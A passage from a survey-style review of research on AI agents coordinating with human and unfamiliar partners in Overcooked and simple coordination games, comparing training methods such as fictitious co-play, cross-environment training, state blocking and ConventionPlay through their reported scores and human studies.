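- *Counter Circuit* has a longer loop around a long counter, with the onions on one side and the pots on the other. Each cook can carry onions all the way round. Alternatively, one cook can put onions on the counter for the other to pick up from the far side, which saves a lot of walking but only works if the other cook takes them.

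Cooks in the ring face the same problem as on the narrow road, except that they can see each other coming and one can turn back.

### Agents that expect a perfect partner

Self-play had already produced programs that beat experts at Go, but Carroll and colleagues explained why that success might not carry over to cooperation. In their example of a competitive game, an agent that assumes a perfect opponent expects to earn 3 points, and it earns 7 if the human opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the agent makes the move that would earn 8 points with a perfect partner, but the human partner responds with the wrong move and the team earns 1. A partner's mistakes lower the team's score, especially when the agent doesn't expect them.

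To test this, Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games between people in each kitchen. They trained one imitation model on half of the games and used it as a training partner. A second model, trained on the other half, stood in for a human during testing. Their human-aware agent began in self-play and gradually switched to playing with the first model.

Self-play agents scored very well when paired with themselves, but with the human proxy they struggled to match even the plain imitation model. The human-aware agent did much better with the proxy. Its advantage over the self-play agent was smaller with real people. It scored higher in most kitchens, but the difference was statistically significant in only some of them. The imitation model also predicted real people much less accurately than it predicted the proxy.

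Carroll and colleagues describe a typical failure. A person stands near the plates and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. Given the layout, the team would save time if the person added the onion and the agent served the soup, but the person goes for a plate. The agent still expects the person to turn round and fetch the onion, so it keeps walking towards its own supply of plates, and the pot stays unfilled.

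Another test used a planning program that computed a nearly optimal plan for both cooks and recomputed it after every step. Its score dropped sharply with the human proxy, largely because it expected the proxy to move optimally. A planner with an exact model of the proxy did well, but one with the other imitation model sometimes got stuck and did far worse. Planning around a partner's habits therefore worked reliably only when the model of those habits was accurate.

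Training with a human model did not make the agents robust either. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) report that they played with the agents Carroll and colleagues released, including the human-aware one, in the simplest of the five kitchens. When a person left plates on several counters, the agents made no useful progress. Some stood in a corner, and others kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

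### A population of experts and beginners

Two years after Carroll and colleagues, Strouse, McKee and colleagues proposed a method that needs no human records. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* calls it fictitious co-play, and it has two stages:

1. Train 32 self-play agents that differ only in their random seed. Save each one three times: before training, when it has reached half of its final score, and at the end.
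2. Train a new agent to score as well as possible with partners drawn at random from these 96 saved versions, which no longer learn.

Partners from different seeds follow different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet. The early versions act as beginners. Since the partners never change, only the new agent can adapt.

Including beginners among the agent's training partners made a large difference. In tests with a human proxy, teams delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent had trained only with finished experts. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Strouse and colleagues later found that people spent little of each game moving. Training with beginners gives an agent experience with partners who stand still for long periods, which it doesn't get from experts.

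In the human study, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with different agents and kitchens. After every two games, they said which of the last two partners they preferred and how strongly. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups on average than teams with a self-play agent, an agent from a population trained together, or an agent trained with a human model. People also preferred the fictitious co-play agent to each of the others. Teams delivered about as many soups with the population-trained agent as with the human-model agent, but people clearly preferred the human-model agent, so, as in Hanabi, their preferences did not depend on score alone.

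The agents' movements may explain why people liked fictitious co-play. One participant said that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me", while others got stuck. In kitchens with two pots, the fictitious co-play agent used its main pot only about 55 per cent of the time, much as people did. The other agents relied heavily on one pot, which works with a training partner that has adjusted to it.

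The comparison with human data was not very demanding, though. Strouse and colleagues recorded five games in each kitchen and used half of the data to build the model that the rival agent trained with. Their result shows that training with a varied population can beat training with a model based on very few games, but not whether it would beat training with a good model. In two-player Hanabi, fictitious co-play scored well below agents trained to play with a model of human play.

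The fictitious co-play population also has limited variety, because every agent in it shares the goal of delivering as many soups as possible. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen that stocks both tomatoes and onions, and a player who prefers to cook only tomato soup. The fictitious co-play agent added onions to the player's tomatoes, making mixed soups that nobody had ordered and that earned nothing.

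*Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) tested agents with 25 people in Coordination Ring and found that the people, too, followed several distinct conventions, so an agent that copied the most common one would clash with many of them. The best agent had trained with partners deliberately given different conventions. Its teams scored higher than people did with an expert human partner, but the difference was only just significant (p = 0.045).

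### Unfamiliar kitchens or unfamiliar conventions?

Gessler and colleagues point out that unfamiliar situations, as well as arbitrary conventions, can cause a gap between self-play and cross-play scores. A stranger may leave a plate somewhere unusual, or arrive at the pot two steps late, creating a situation the agent never met in training. The agent may then fail even though the two cooks' plans are compatible.

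They illustrate this with a variation on Cat and Dog. Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button controls two light bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the animal determines which of the two lights up. Bob can therefore tell the animal from whether the bulb's number is odd or even, whichever button Alice presses, so the players don't need to agree on anything. But when the two train together in self-play, Alice settles on one button and Bob learns to read only its two bulbs. With a different Alice, he sees an unfamiliar bulb and often guesses wrong. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random was right with every partner.

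Gessler and colleagues then tested how much of the problem in Overcooked had this cause. They trained ten agents by self-play, paired them with one another in trial games, and saved every tenth situation that arose. Each agent then continued training only with copies of itself, but started its practice games from these saved situations. The researchers repeated the procedure ten times. The agents never trained with one another, so they had no chance to develop shared conventions.

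| Kitchen | Self-play, ordinary training | Cross-play, ordinary training | Self-play, varied starts | Cross-play, varied starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

In two kitchens, there was no performance gap between familiar and unfamiliar partners. In Forced Coordination, where a wall of counters separates the cooks, training from varied starting states closed nearly all of the gap. Gessler and colleagues conclude that Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination because most failures come from unfamiliar situations.

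The figures support that conclusion less well in the two kitchens that later studies rely on most. Varied starts reduced the gap from 118 points to 71 in Coordination Ring and from 104 to 44 in Counter Circuit. Some of the remaining gap could come from unfamiliar situations that the procedure missed. But the ring also requires the cooks to choose a direction, and an agent that has practiced in more situations still doesn't know which direction a stranger will choose.

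### Hiding the recipe

In the original game, both cooks see everything and nothing is random, so a pair could in principle memorise a fixed sequence of moves. Gessler and colleagues designed OvercookedV2 to prevent this. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) groups the changes into three kinds. Each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, and sometimes only one of them can see the recipe. The game picks recipes at random. The cooks can also communicate, in some ways that require an agreed code and others that don't.

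The new version has three types of task, each in two layouts:

- *Grounded coordination* extends Cat and Dog to a full game. The cook who knows the recipe can signal it with an arbitrary code, or press a button that reveals it to the other cook.
- *Test-time protocol formation* has no policy that works with every partner from the start. The cooks have to establish the meaning of their signals while they play, which requires an agent that can work out a partner's convention as it goes.
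- *Demonstration cooking* lets the informed cook show the recipe by cooking it. The other cook has to infer it from the ingredients that its partner carries.

Gessler and colleagues found that exposure to varied situations was no longer enough. Other-play improved scores with unfamiliar partners in some layouts, but every method they tried did poorly in many layouts, especially those where partners had to form a protocol during the game.

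The later paper *Expected Return Symmetries* reports some progress in the simpler grounded layout, where agents trained by other-play with learned symmetries averaged 15.8 in cross-play, compared with 6.74 for self-play agents. The self-play pairs were either highly compatible or highly incompatible, as one would expect if they were using different codes.

In the simpler demonstration layout, Benintendi and colleagues found that self-play agents scored 167.6 with their own partners and 104.2 with strangers. With strangers, other-play agents scored 116.8, high-entropy agents 125.3, and agents that could see each other's attention 132.2. The standard errors were 11 points for other-play and 14 for high-entropy, so the order of the three methods is uncertain. The attention signal could not have helped much in this layout, because the cooks' fields of view overlapped for only about 262 of the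 400 steps.

Benintendi and colleagues obtained a far higher other-play score than the 47 that Gessler and colleagues reported for the same layout. They attribute the difference to how the agents saw the kitchen. In the original experiment, each agent's view was placed on a map of the whole kitchen, and the agents developed conventions tied to fixed positions on that map. Swapping ingredient names did nothing to discourage these conventions. The score rose when the view was centred on the agent instead. A designer who lists only the obvious symmetries may therefore leave other arbitrary conventions in place.

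### High scores without teamwork

In Counter Circuit, a good cook can make soup alone while a useless partner stands aside, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that the two worked together. *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether they did.

The measure describes each action by the facts that must be true before it and the facts that it changes. Picking an onion up from a counter, for example, requires an onion to be there. If one cook's action makes a fact true and the other cook's later action needs that fact, the two actions are *interdependent*. An interdependence is *constructive* if it meets two further conditions:

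- The object ends up contributing to the goal, as an onion does when it goes into a soup that the team serves.
- The object does not merely go back and forth. The giver must not get it back in the same state, and the receiver must not have held it in that state before.

When you put an onion on the counter and your partner takes it, that counts as one constructive interdependence if your partner cooks it, but not if they put it back and you pick it up again.

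Biswas and colleagues first tested four kinds of agent, all trained with varied populations of partners, in the Overcooked layout Counter Circuit. Each agent was paired with a scripted cook that kept putting onions on the counter for it to use. Fictitious co-play agents and agents trained by a method called HSP took none of the onions, and their teams scored nothing. Teams with agents trained by the other two methods, COLE and MEP, scored 36 and 43 points, but the agents ignored 89 and 76 per cent of the onions, respectively.

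They then ran a study with 36 people, five of whom took part in a pilot. It compared Counter Circuit, where cooperation is optional, with Forced Coordination, where neither cook can make a soup alone:

| Agent | Score, optional | Constructive, optional | Offers ignored, optional | Score, required | Constructive, required | Offers ignored, required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.9 | 70% | 56.9 | 11.4 | 38% |
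| MEP | 50.0 | 0.9 | 82% | 44.1 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.4 | 81% | 60.6 | 12.1 | 41% |
| Fictitious co-play | 22.6 | 1.0 | 98% | 35.3 | 7.1 | 37% |

A team's score correlated strongly with its number of constructive interdependencies when cooperation was required (r = 0.81), but only weakly when it was optional (r = 0.19).

The layout of Forced Coordination nearly guarantees the strong correlation between hand-offs and score. Three onions and a plate have to cross the counter for every soup, so a team makes four hand-offs for every 20 points. At that rate, COLE's 56.9 points should come with 11.4 hand-offs, which matches the table, and the other rows come almost as close. The weak correlation is more informative because it shows that a team in an open kitchen can score well with hardly any hand-offs.

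The share of ignored offers may exaggerate how uncooperative the agents were. The measure counts any onion placed on a counter as an offer, although a person might put one down just to free their hands. It also tracks only objects, so it doesn't count an agent stepping aside to let someone through as cooperation. In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues gave agents an extra training reward for constructive interdependencies. The agents learned to create more of them, and their task scores during training stayed about the same.

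### One training partner, countless kitchens

All these agents trained in the kitchen where they were later tested. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead trained an agent with a copy of itself in constantly changing kitchens. Their program takes the walls of one of the five original kitchens, places pots, onions, plates and serving points at random, checks that the cooks can reach what they need, and rotates the result. It can produce about 10¹⁷ different kitchens. The researchers kept the five original layouts out of training to use as tests.

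The idea is that an agent trained in one fixed kitchen can learn "go to the third square from the left and interact", which is useless in any other kitchen. An agent that must cook in any kitchen has to learn something like "take an onion to a pot". It also meets its partner in so many arrangements that a habit tied to one of them rarely helps.

Jha and colleagues first tried this in a small game where two agents start on opposite sides of a grid and must stand on different green squares. In the standard arrangement, red can go up and blue down, or the reverse. Self-play agents settled on one plan and failed with strangers who had settled on the other. Agents trained with random starting points and targets had never seen the standard arrangement, but they earned 0.931 of the maximum reward with strangers, compared with the 0.955 a perfectly adaptive agent would have earned.

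Averaged over the five original Overcooked kitchens, these agents also did better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained in those kitchens by fictitious co-play or E3T. E3T is a self-play method that makes the training partner act partly at random and teaches the agent to predict the partner's moves. In 100 newly generated kitchens, the fictitious co-play and E3T agents scored zero.

Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people, half of whom played in Coordination Ring and half in Counter Circuit. The cross-environment agents, which had never seen either kitchen, scored higher than fictitious co-play but lower than E3T, which had trained in both. Yet people rated the cross-environment agents above all the others on average across seven questions, and found them the most adaptive, the most consistent in their actions and the least frustrating. People also rated a version with some extra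 training in the test kitchen significantly higher than E3T.

The cross-environment agents also bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest the agents learned a general norm of keeping out of the other cook's way because it is useful in almost any kitchen. This would explain both the good ratings and the lower scores, since an agent that gives way to a slow or inefficient player loses time. The evidence for the norm is indirect, because the researchers counted collisions and watched the agents play but did not test whether giving way caused the higher ratings. The answers to the seven questions were also closely correlated, so people may have called an agent consistent partly because they liked it.

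### Adding varied partners

Agents trained in constantly changing kitchens still develop some arbitrary conventions. Zhang and colleagues compared how a population of agents, each trained by self-play across generated kitchens, acted in identical situations. When holding an onion at the bottom left of Coordination Ring, some agents preferred to go up, which starts a clockwise lap, and others preferred to go right, which starts an anticlockwise one. In one position in Counter Circuit, some agents preferred to walk left, while others turned to the nearby pot.

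The split in the ring may occur because rotating a kitchen turns left into up but leaves clockwise unchanged. A habit of always walking clockwise therefore works in every rotated version, and nothing in training discourages it. Other-play missed some Hanabi conventions for the same reason.

Zhang and colleagues used these differences to train a better partner. They took six such agents, saved each one early, midway and late in training, and trained a new agent with this population across generated kitchens. Its objective is to maximise the average score over both kitchens *m* and partners π_p:

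J(π) = E[S(π, π_p; *m*)]

Fictitious co-play trains an agent with many partners in one kitchen, while cross-environment training uses many kitchens but only a copy of the agent as partner. Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two without much success. Zhang and colleagues added a task in which the agent predicts what the kitchen will look like one step later. The agent knows its own move, so to predict well it must anticipate its partner's. Cross-play scores were clearly lower without this task.

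Varied partners helped most in a foraging game where two agents must choose the same one of two targets. Agents trained in varied environments but without varied partners coped well with new target positions but not with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with varied environments and partners. In Overcooked, agents trained with the new method had the highest average cross-play score of all the methods tested, in the five original kitchens and in 100 generated ones.

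In a study with 73 people playing in Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, the new agents scored significantly higher than all five baselines, including fictitious co-play and the earlier cross-environment agents. Players rated the new agents as the most adaptive, the least frustrating and the least likely to get in the way.

The agents also adjusted to their partner's skill. In one situation in the ring, the upper pot holds two onions, the right-hand pot holds one, and the agent is carrying another. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually puts its onion in the nearer, right-hand pot and leaves the partner to fill the rest. With a beginner, it more often walks to the upper pot so that at least one soup starts to cook.

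### Partners who take detours

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, found a way to vary the partners without building new kitchens. They train a second set of agents that lose points whenever the game enters a chosen situation *s̃*, such as a cook standing on a particular square:

reward in training = ordinary reward − α, if the next situation is *s̃*

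The blocked agents learn to cook while avoiding that situation, for example by walking the other way round the counter. In practice, they receive a penalty that grows as the game gets closer to the blocked situation. The main agent earns the ordinary reward and trains half the time with these partners and half with copies of itself.

Blocking something essential, such as the square where cooks collect plates, would produce useless partners. The program therefore estimates ΔV, the amount by which each block would lower the team's expected score, and by the end of training it chooses blocks with probability proportional to exp(−ΔV). If one block lowers the expected score by 2 units and another doesn't lower it at all, the first is about 0.14 times as likely to be chosen.

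Kang and colleagues trained ten agents with each method and compared their average scores:

| Method | Ring, self-play | Ring, cross-play | Circuit, self-play | Circuit, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 287 | 41 | 158 | 32 |
| Fictitious co-play | 159 | 166 | 103 | 107 |
| E3T | 181 | 98 | 121 | 38 |
| Cross-environment | 203 | 175 | 82 | 52 |
| State blocking | 333 | 316 | 246 | 168 |

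State blocking did best by a wide margin in Kang and colleagues' tests, but the rest of their ranking conflicts with earlier results. Across all five kitchens, fictitious co-play averaged about 224 points in cross-play and cross-environment training about 156, whereas Jha and colleagues had found cross-environment training ahead. Jha and colleagues gave every method three billion training steps, while Kang and colleagues gave most methods 30 million and only cross-environment training three billion. Kang and colleagues also tuned state blocking separately for each kitchen, which may have added to its lead.

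In the study with people, each of 40 participants played 35 one-minute games, one with each of seven methods in each of the five kitchens, without knowing which method controlled their partner. State blocking scored highest in every kitchen and received the best ratings for coordination. It also had the fewest collisions per delivery, meaning times when a cook tried to move and was blocked.

Counting collisions per delivery favours agents that deliver more. Teams with the state-blocking agent averaged 2.9 deliveries per game, and teams with the fictitious co-play agent averaged 1.4. If both kinds of team had collided equally often, the state-blocking teams would still have had about half as many collisions per delivery. Jha and colleagues did not divide collisions by deliveries, which avoids this problem, but an agent that avoids people by doing very little would score well on their measure.

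The number of objects one cook took over from the other is perhaps more informative. It averaged 2.2 per game with state blocking and only 0.7 with E3T, although E3T teams delivered almost as many soups (2.6 against 2.9). This agrees with Biswas and colleagues' finding that teams can score well with little teamwork. In one recorded game in Counter Circuit, a person passed an ingredient across the counter to a self-play agent, which bumped into the person and carried on alone. In the same situation, the state-blocking agent took the ingredient and completed the delivery.

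### When variety can replace a convention

Kang and colleagues also tested their method on a task that depends almost entirely on conventions. Four agents start in the middle of a small grid and must spread out to four targets, which they can divide in 24 equally good ways. Self-play agents scored 990 with their own partners but 77 with strangers, and fictitious co-play agents scored 236 with strangers. State-blocking agents scored 957 with strangers. They had no agreed division of the targets, but they had trained with partners who headed for different ones, and every agent could see where the others were going.

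Varied training works well in these games because a partner's movements reveal its plan early enough for the agent to respond. If an agent meets someone coming the other way in the ring-shaped kitchen, it can turn round and lose only a few steps. OvercookedV2 removes this advantage by hiding the recipe or the partner, and agents with varied training still fail with strangers under those conditions. Similarly, a Hanabi player may have to act on a red hint before anything shows what the partner meant by it.

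State-blocking agents needed to train with partners that cooked efficiently as well as partners that did things differently. In Counter Circuit, they scored 168 with partners they had never met. The score fell to 38 when training left out the partners that took detours, and to 69 when it left out the ordinary self-play partners.

None of these experiments gave people a rule to follow. An experiment could tell players in one sentence that their partner will always walk clockwise round the ring. Comparing this agent with an adaptive one would show how much the rule helps. The rule would save the time that two adaptive cooks spend working out who should turn back. If a player forgot it, an agent that always walked clockwise would block the corridor, while one that only started clockwise could still give way.

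## Agents that recognise a partner's convention and lead or follow

Agents trained with a varied population of partners tend to follow whatever convention their partner uses, because each partner in training had one fixed way of doing things. The pair can then miss a better convention that both know. In the same way, if one stranger opens in broken French and the other politely replies in French, they may never discover that both are fluent in Spanish. The agents in *ConventionPlay* also learn to try a better convention first, and to give way if the partner can't follow.

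The method draws on the earlier ideas that an agent can learn what a task requires separately from its partners' habits, and that designers can deliberately create partners whose habits conflict.

### What the rules require and what a convention adds

*On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (Shih, Sawhney and colleagues, 2021) separates behaviour that follows from a task's rules from behaviour that partners settle by convention. A small lever game illustrates the difference. Two players each pull one of four levers and earn a point if they both pull the same paying lever. In situation A, only lever 1 pays, so the rules lead any sensible partner to pull it. In situation B, levers 2 and 4 pay equally well, so each pair needs a convention for which one to pull.

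Their agent has one network for the task, which it uses with everybody, and another for each partner. To choose a lever, it multiplies the two networks' probabilities and rescales the results to add up to 1. Training pushes the task network towards the average of the agent's best responses to all its partners. If half of them use lever 2 in situation B and half use lever 4, the task network gives each of these levers a probability of 1/2. Suppose the network for one partner gives lever 2 a probability of 0.6, lever 4 a probability of 0.2 and the others 0.1 each. The products are 0.3 for lever 2, 0.1 for lever 4 and 0 for the others, so the agent pulls lever 2 three times in four. With a new partner, it keeps the task network and starts a fresh partner network, so it doesn't spend time trying levers 1 and 3.

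Shih and colleagues also tested whether people carry conventions from one task to the next. They had 23 pairs play a lever game from separate rooms, with five tries at each situation, and then gave the same pairs a new set of situations. Pairs coordinated much better on their first try when the new task offered the same two good levers as before than when it offered an unfamiliar two.

The agents adapted to new partners better than the alternatives the researchers tried. But they had to know which partner they were facing and train further with each new one, neither of which is possible in a single game with a stranger.

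### Partners made to disagree

An agent can only learn about different habits if its training partners have them. Two cooks who take different paths to the same pot look different but get along perfectly well. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* therefore treats conventions as different only if they fail together. The method trains agents one after another, and each new agent π maximises

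J(π, π) − αJ(π, π\*) + βJ_M

where π\* is the earlier agent that π works with best, and α and β are weights. The first two terms reward π for scoring well with itself and badly with π\*.

With those two terms alone, agents learn to cheat. A cook might start by putting a plate in an odd place. A copy of itself picks the plate up, and the two then cook normally. If the plate isn't picked up, the cook treats its partner as a stranger and ruins the game. The pair then scores badly, as training requires, even if both agents would otherwise cook in the same way.

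The last term, for "mixed play", discourages this. The game begins with a random mixture of moves by π and π\*, and at an unannounced moment π takes over both players and starts earning ordinary points. An agent that sees an untouched plate can therefore no longer be sure that sabotage will be rewarded. The researchers tested this in a game where two players on a short beam try to land on the same spot. Without mixed play, agents using the second convention stepped off the beam in 16 per cent of games with agents using the first. With β = 0.5 they never did, and they got a perfect score when paired with themselves. With β = 1, they repeated the first convention's moves in 24 per cent of games.

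The agent that outscored an expert human partner in Coordination Ring had trained on eight such conventions. Its teams served an average of 3.68 dishes per game and the expert's served 3.25, but the expert's average comes from a separate group of only eight people who played in person. Without mixed play, the agent's teams averaged 2.48 dishes, and those of an ordinary self-play agent averaged 2.08. A classifier matched 20 of the agent's 25 human partners mainly to one convention, three to another and two to a third, and nobody kept to a single convention throughout.

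The agent had no memory, so it could not keep to a pattern it had established with the player. One player said that "you get into a flow, which the AI breaks after a while".

### Conventions as blocks of compatible agents

The April 2026 version of *ConventionPlay* defines a convention as a set of policies that work well together and badly with policies from other sets. Two margins, ε and δ, make this exact, with δ > ε ≥ 0:

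- If π and π′ follow the same convention, J(π, π′) ≥ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − ε.
- If they follow different conventions, J(π, π′) ≤ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − δ.

Suppose S₁ and S₂ speak only Spanish, F₁ and F₂ speak only French, and the pairs score as follows:

| | S₁ | S₂ | F₁ | F₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **S₁** | 10 | 9 | 1 | 2 |
| **S₂** | 9 | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| **F₁** | 1 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| **F₂** | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |

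The two Spanish speakers score 9 together, one less than either scores with itself, so ε = 1 is large enough. A mixed pair scores at most 2. The lower of its members' self-play scores is 6, so mixing conventions lowers the score by at least 4 points and δ can be 4. Unlike Lewis's definition, this one does not depend on what anyone expects or knows.

A bilingual agent that scores 10 with itself, 9 with Spanish speakers and 6 with French speakers satisfies the first condition with either group. But if it counts as a Spanish speaker, the second condition allows it at most 6 − 4 = 2 points with F₁, and it scores 6. The April definition therefore can't classify an agent that has mastered two conventions, although the method is mainly about such agents. The October version, *ConventionPlay*, drops the margins and lets the sets overlap, so the bilingual agent can belong to both.

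The October method finds conventions by grouping agents whose rows in the matrix look alike. The researchers had to specify the number of groups, which they could do because they already knew the tasks.

*Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* also groups partners by cross-play, but trains a specialist for each group. During a game, the agent predicts the partner's intentions and uses the specialist for the best-fitting group. Its developers worried that a single agent trained with many partners would learn one compromise for all of them. In a 16-round signalling game, their method pulled ahead of the single agent as the number of training partners grew. The agent still only follows, because every specialist adapts to what the partner is already doing.

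### Followers with limited abilities

ConventionPlay trains its agents in three stages:

1. Train agents by self-play from different random seeds. Each ends up with one fixed convention.
2. Train followers, each with partners from only some of the conventions. In the October version, every follower learns at least two conventions and none learns them all.
3. Train the final agent with all the agents from the first two stages.

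The partners in the last stage vary in their abilities, so the agent has to find out what each one can do. If they could all manage every convention, the agent could insist on the best one, and if none of them could adapt, it should always follow its partner's convention.

Whether an agent should try to lead its partner to a better convention depends on how likely the partner is to switch. Suppose a game has 20 rounds, and the partner starts with a convention worth 2 points a round but may also know one worth 5. Following immediately earns about 40 points. If the agent instead tries the better convention for four rounds and scores nothing in them, it then earns 16 × 5 = 80 points if the partner switches and 16 × 2 = 32 if the agent has to give in. If the partner switches with probability *p*, trying earns 80*p* + 32(1 − *p*) points on average, which is more than 40 when *p* is above 1/6.

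The April version trained followers only with partners whose self-play scores fell below a certain ceiling. Scores could not distinguish between conventions of equal value, so the October version samples partners from the groups it finds in the matrix. The groups also help with conventions that self-play rarely discovers. In one test with four equally good conventions, most of the self-play agents had found the easiest. Picking a convention first and then an agent that uses it produced a generalist that scored up to 40 per cent higher with partners spread evenly over the four.

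### Better with partners who can change

The October version tests the agents on three tasks:

- In the *matching game*, two agents choose among eight actions in each of 20 rounds and score only when they choose the same one. They can see their partner's last three actions.
- In *rendezvous*, they move around a plane and must meet at one of six landmarks.
- In *Task-Relay*, they build an object together by one of five methods. Only the agent holding the object can work on it, and changing tools takes time.

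The rivals included fictitious co-play, three methods for producing varied partners (among them the diverse-conventions method), and SyKLRBR, which trains agents in levels, each responding to the levels below. The table shows scores as a percentage of the best achievable score with each partner, in versions of the tasks where every convention has a different value. "Best rival" means the rival that scored highest in that test.

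| Task | Fixed partners: ConventionPlay | Fixed: best rival | Trained followers: ConventionPlay | Trained followers: best rival | Hand-written followers: ConventionPlay | Hand-written followers: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching game | 86 | 95 | 81 | 64 | 51 | 49 |
| Rendezvous | 97 | 88 | 91 | 75 | 78 | 63 |
| Task-Relay | 63 | 61 | 67 | 18 | 68 | 29 |

The biggest gains came in Task-Relay. ConventionPlay agents commit to a method first, whereas the rival agents and their adaptive partners often got stuck, each repeating harmless actions while waiting for the other to commit.

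The researchers made the trained followers by the same procedure as ConventionPlay's own training partners, so that comparison favours ConventionPlay. With the hand-written followers, which are a fairer test, ConventionPlay kept a clear lead in two tasks but not in the matching game. In that game, a follower repeated one action until it saw the only other action it knew, so the agent had to find that action among seven.

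Probing lowers the agent's reward when its partner can't change. The researchers put the loss at 0 to 5 per cent of average reward when conventions differ in value, but in the matching game it was 9 percentage points on the measure in the table. That measure gives full weight to partners stuck with a poor convention, whom the agent tries hardest to move. The agent tried for three to six of the 20 rounds to shift a partner who knew only the worst convention, while most rivals gave in after one to three.

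Two ConventionPlay agents do not always work well together. In the April version's matching game with unequal payoffs, they reached 60 per cent of the best score, compared with 92 per cent for two SyKLRBR agents. Both may have been trying to lead. All the partners in both versions were programs, so it is still unknown how people would react to an agent that ignores their first few moves.

### Two partners who both switch

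Adapting to a partner can fail even in the simplest repeated game. Two partners must go to the same one of two doors, X and Y. They can't talk, but after each round they see where the other went. Suppose they miss each other in round one:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both switch after a miss | X, Y | Y, X | X, Y | Y, X |
| One stays, the other switches | X, Y | X, X | X, X | X, X |

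Two partners who both adapt in this way never meet, and neither do two steady partners who miss once. If one partner is steady and the other adapts, they meet in round two.

If both choose at random in round one and stay put once they have met, the expected number of meetings in 20 rounds is:

| | Partner stays after a miss | Partner switches | Partner tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stays** | 10 | 19.5 | 19 |
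| **Switches** | 19.5 | 10 | 19 |
| **Tosses a coin** | 19 | 19 | 19 |

Adapting and staying predictable each work only with a partner who does the other, so neither is better in itself. The partners must therefore also coordinate on who adapts. A machine could settle this by announcing "I always stay", provided the partner believed it and switched. This would avoid only half a miss on average compared with tossing a coin, which hardly matters when choosing doors but would matter a great deal if a miss were a collision.

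Kuusisto and Rönnholm (2021), in *The Optimal Way to Play the Most Difficult Repeated Coordination Games*, proved that with two doors, partners who have no way to tell their roles apart can do no better than toss coins. They need two rounds on average to meet, and no rule guarantees that they ever will. With three doors, partners who choose different doors in round one leave exactly one unused, and both can go there in round two. Haller and Crawford (1990), in *Learning How to Cooperate*, had earlier analysed games in which players use precedents as focal points in this way. Unequal payoffs can also break the tie, and most of ConventionPlay's advantage appears in tasks that have them.

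### When experimenting never pays

An agent that keeps experimenting can also prevent its partner from settling. Loftin and Oliehoek (2022), in *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies*, consider Alice and Bob, who earn 1 point whenever they choose the same option. Suppose there are ten options. Bob chooses at random until Alice has kept to one option for longer than he expected, and then he joins her. If Alice stuck with any one option, she would eventually earn 1 point every round. But if her learning method never stops trying alternatives, Bob can predict roughly when she will switch and wait until after that to join her, so she earns little more than 0.1 points a round.

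An Alice who eventually settles on one option may do so too early. Bob may join her on one particular option and choose at random whenever she takes any other. If she settles before discovering that option, she never finds it. Loftin and Oliehoek proved that every learning method falls short with some partner of this general kind, even though the partner forgives all early mistakes and would cooperate fully if the learner stuck to the right choice.

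Bob has to know Alice's learning method in advance, so she is unlikely to meet a partner like him by chance. The proof rules out a guarantee that covers every partner, but an agent could still do well with ordinary ones. Loftin and Oliehoek suggest assuming that partners adapt for a reason, for instance by responding sensibly to simpler players. ConventionPlay, which Loftin also worked on, makes this kind of assumption by training with fixed agents and agents that follow them.

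### Partners with adjustable settings

People could avoid some of this guesswork by deciding in advance how the agent should behave. In *Controllable Complementarity*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) built Overcooked agents with adjustable preferences. In each practice game, random weights raised or lowered the agent's own reward for putting onions in a pot, plating soup and delivering it. The agent could see the weights, so it learned to adjust its behaviour to them.

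In a first experiment, 59 people played with this agent and with an ordinary self-play agent. The adjustable agent's settings were neutral and hidden from the players. In four of five kitchens, people delivered more soups with the adjustable agent and usually preferred it.

The second experiment had 116 participants. Each played in two kitchens with three versions of the agent: one whose settings they chose, one with visible settings they couldn't change, and one with hidden settings. They could encourage, discourage or leave neutral two jobs, filling pots and delivering soup. After three games with each version, they chose a partner for a final game. They also rated the agent after every game on a scale that the researchers divided into 21 steps. The table gives the estimated effects on the ratings, with the other measured factors held constant:

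| | Predictable | Effective | Enjoyable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, fixed settings (against hidden) | +1.76 | +0.39 (not significant) | +0.18 (not significant) |
| Settings chosen by the player (against hidden) | +2.09 | +1.55 | +1.39 |
| Each extra soup delivered | +0.90 | +1.25 | +1.23 |

Showing people the agent's settings, which is close to announcing a rule, made the agent seem more predictable but not clearly more effective or enjoyable. Letting people choose the settings increased their enjoyment about as much as one extra soup in the game did. In a separate comparison of the two versions with visible settings, people rated the one they controlled 0.94 steps more effective and 0.83 steps more enjoyable, but about equally predictable (a difference of 0.01). In every kitchen, the researchers' model predicted that most people would choose the controllable partner for the final game.

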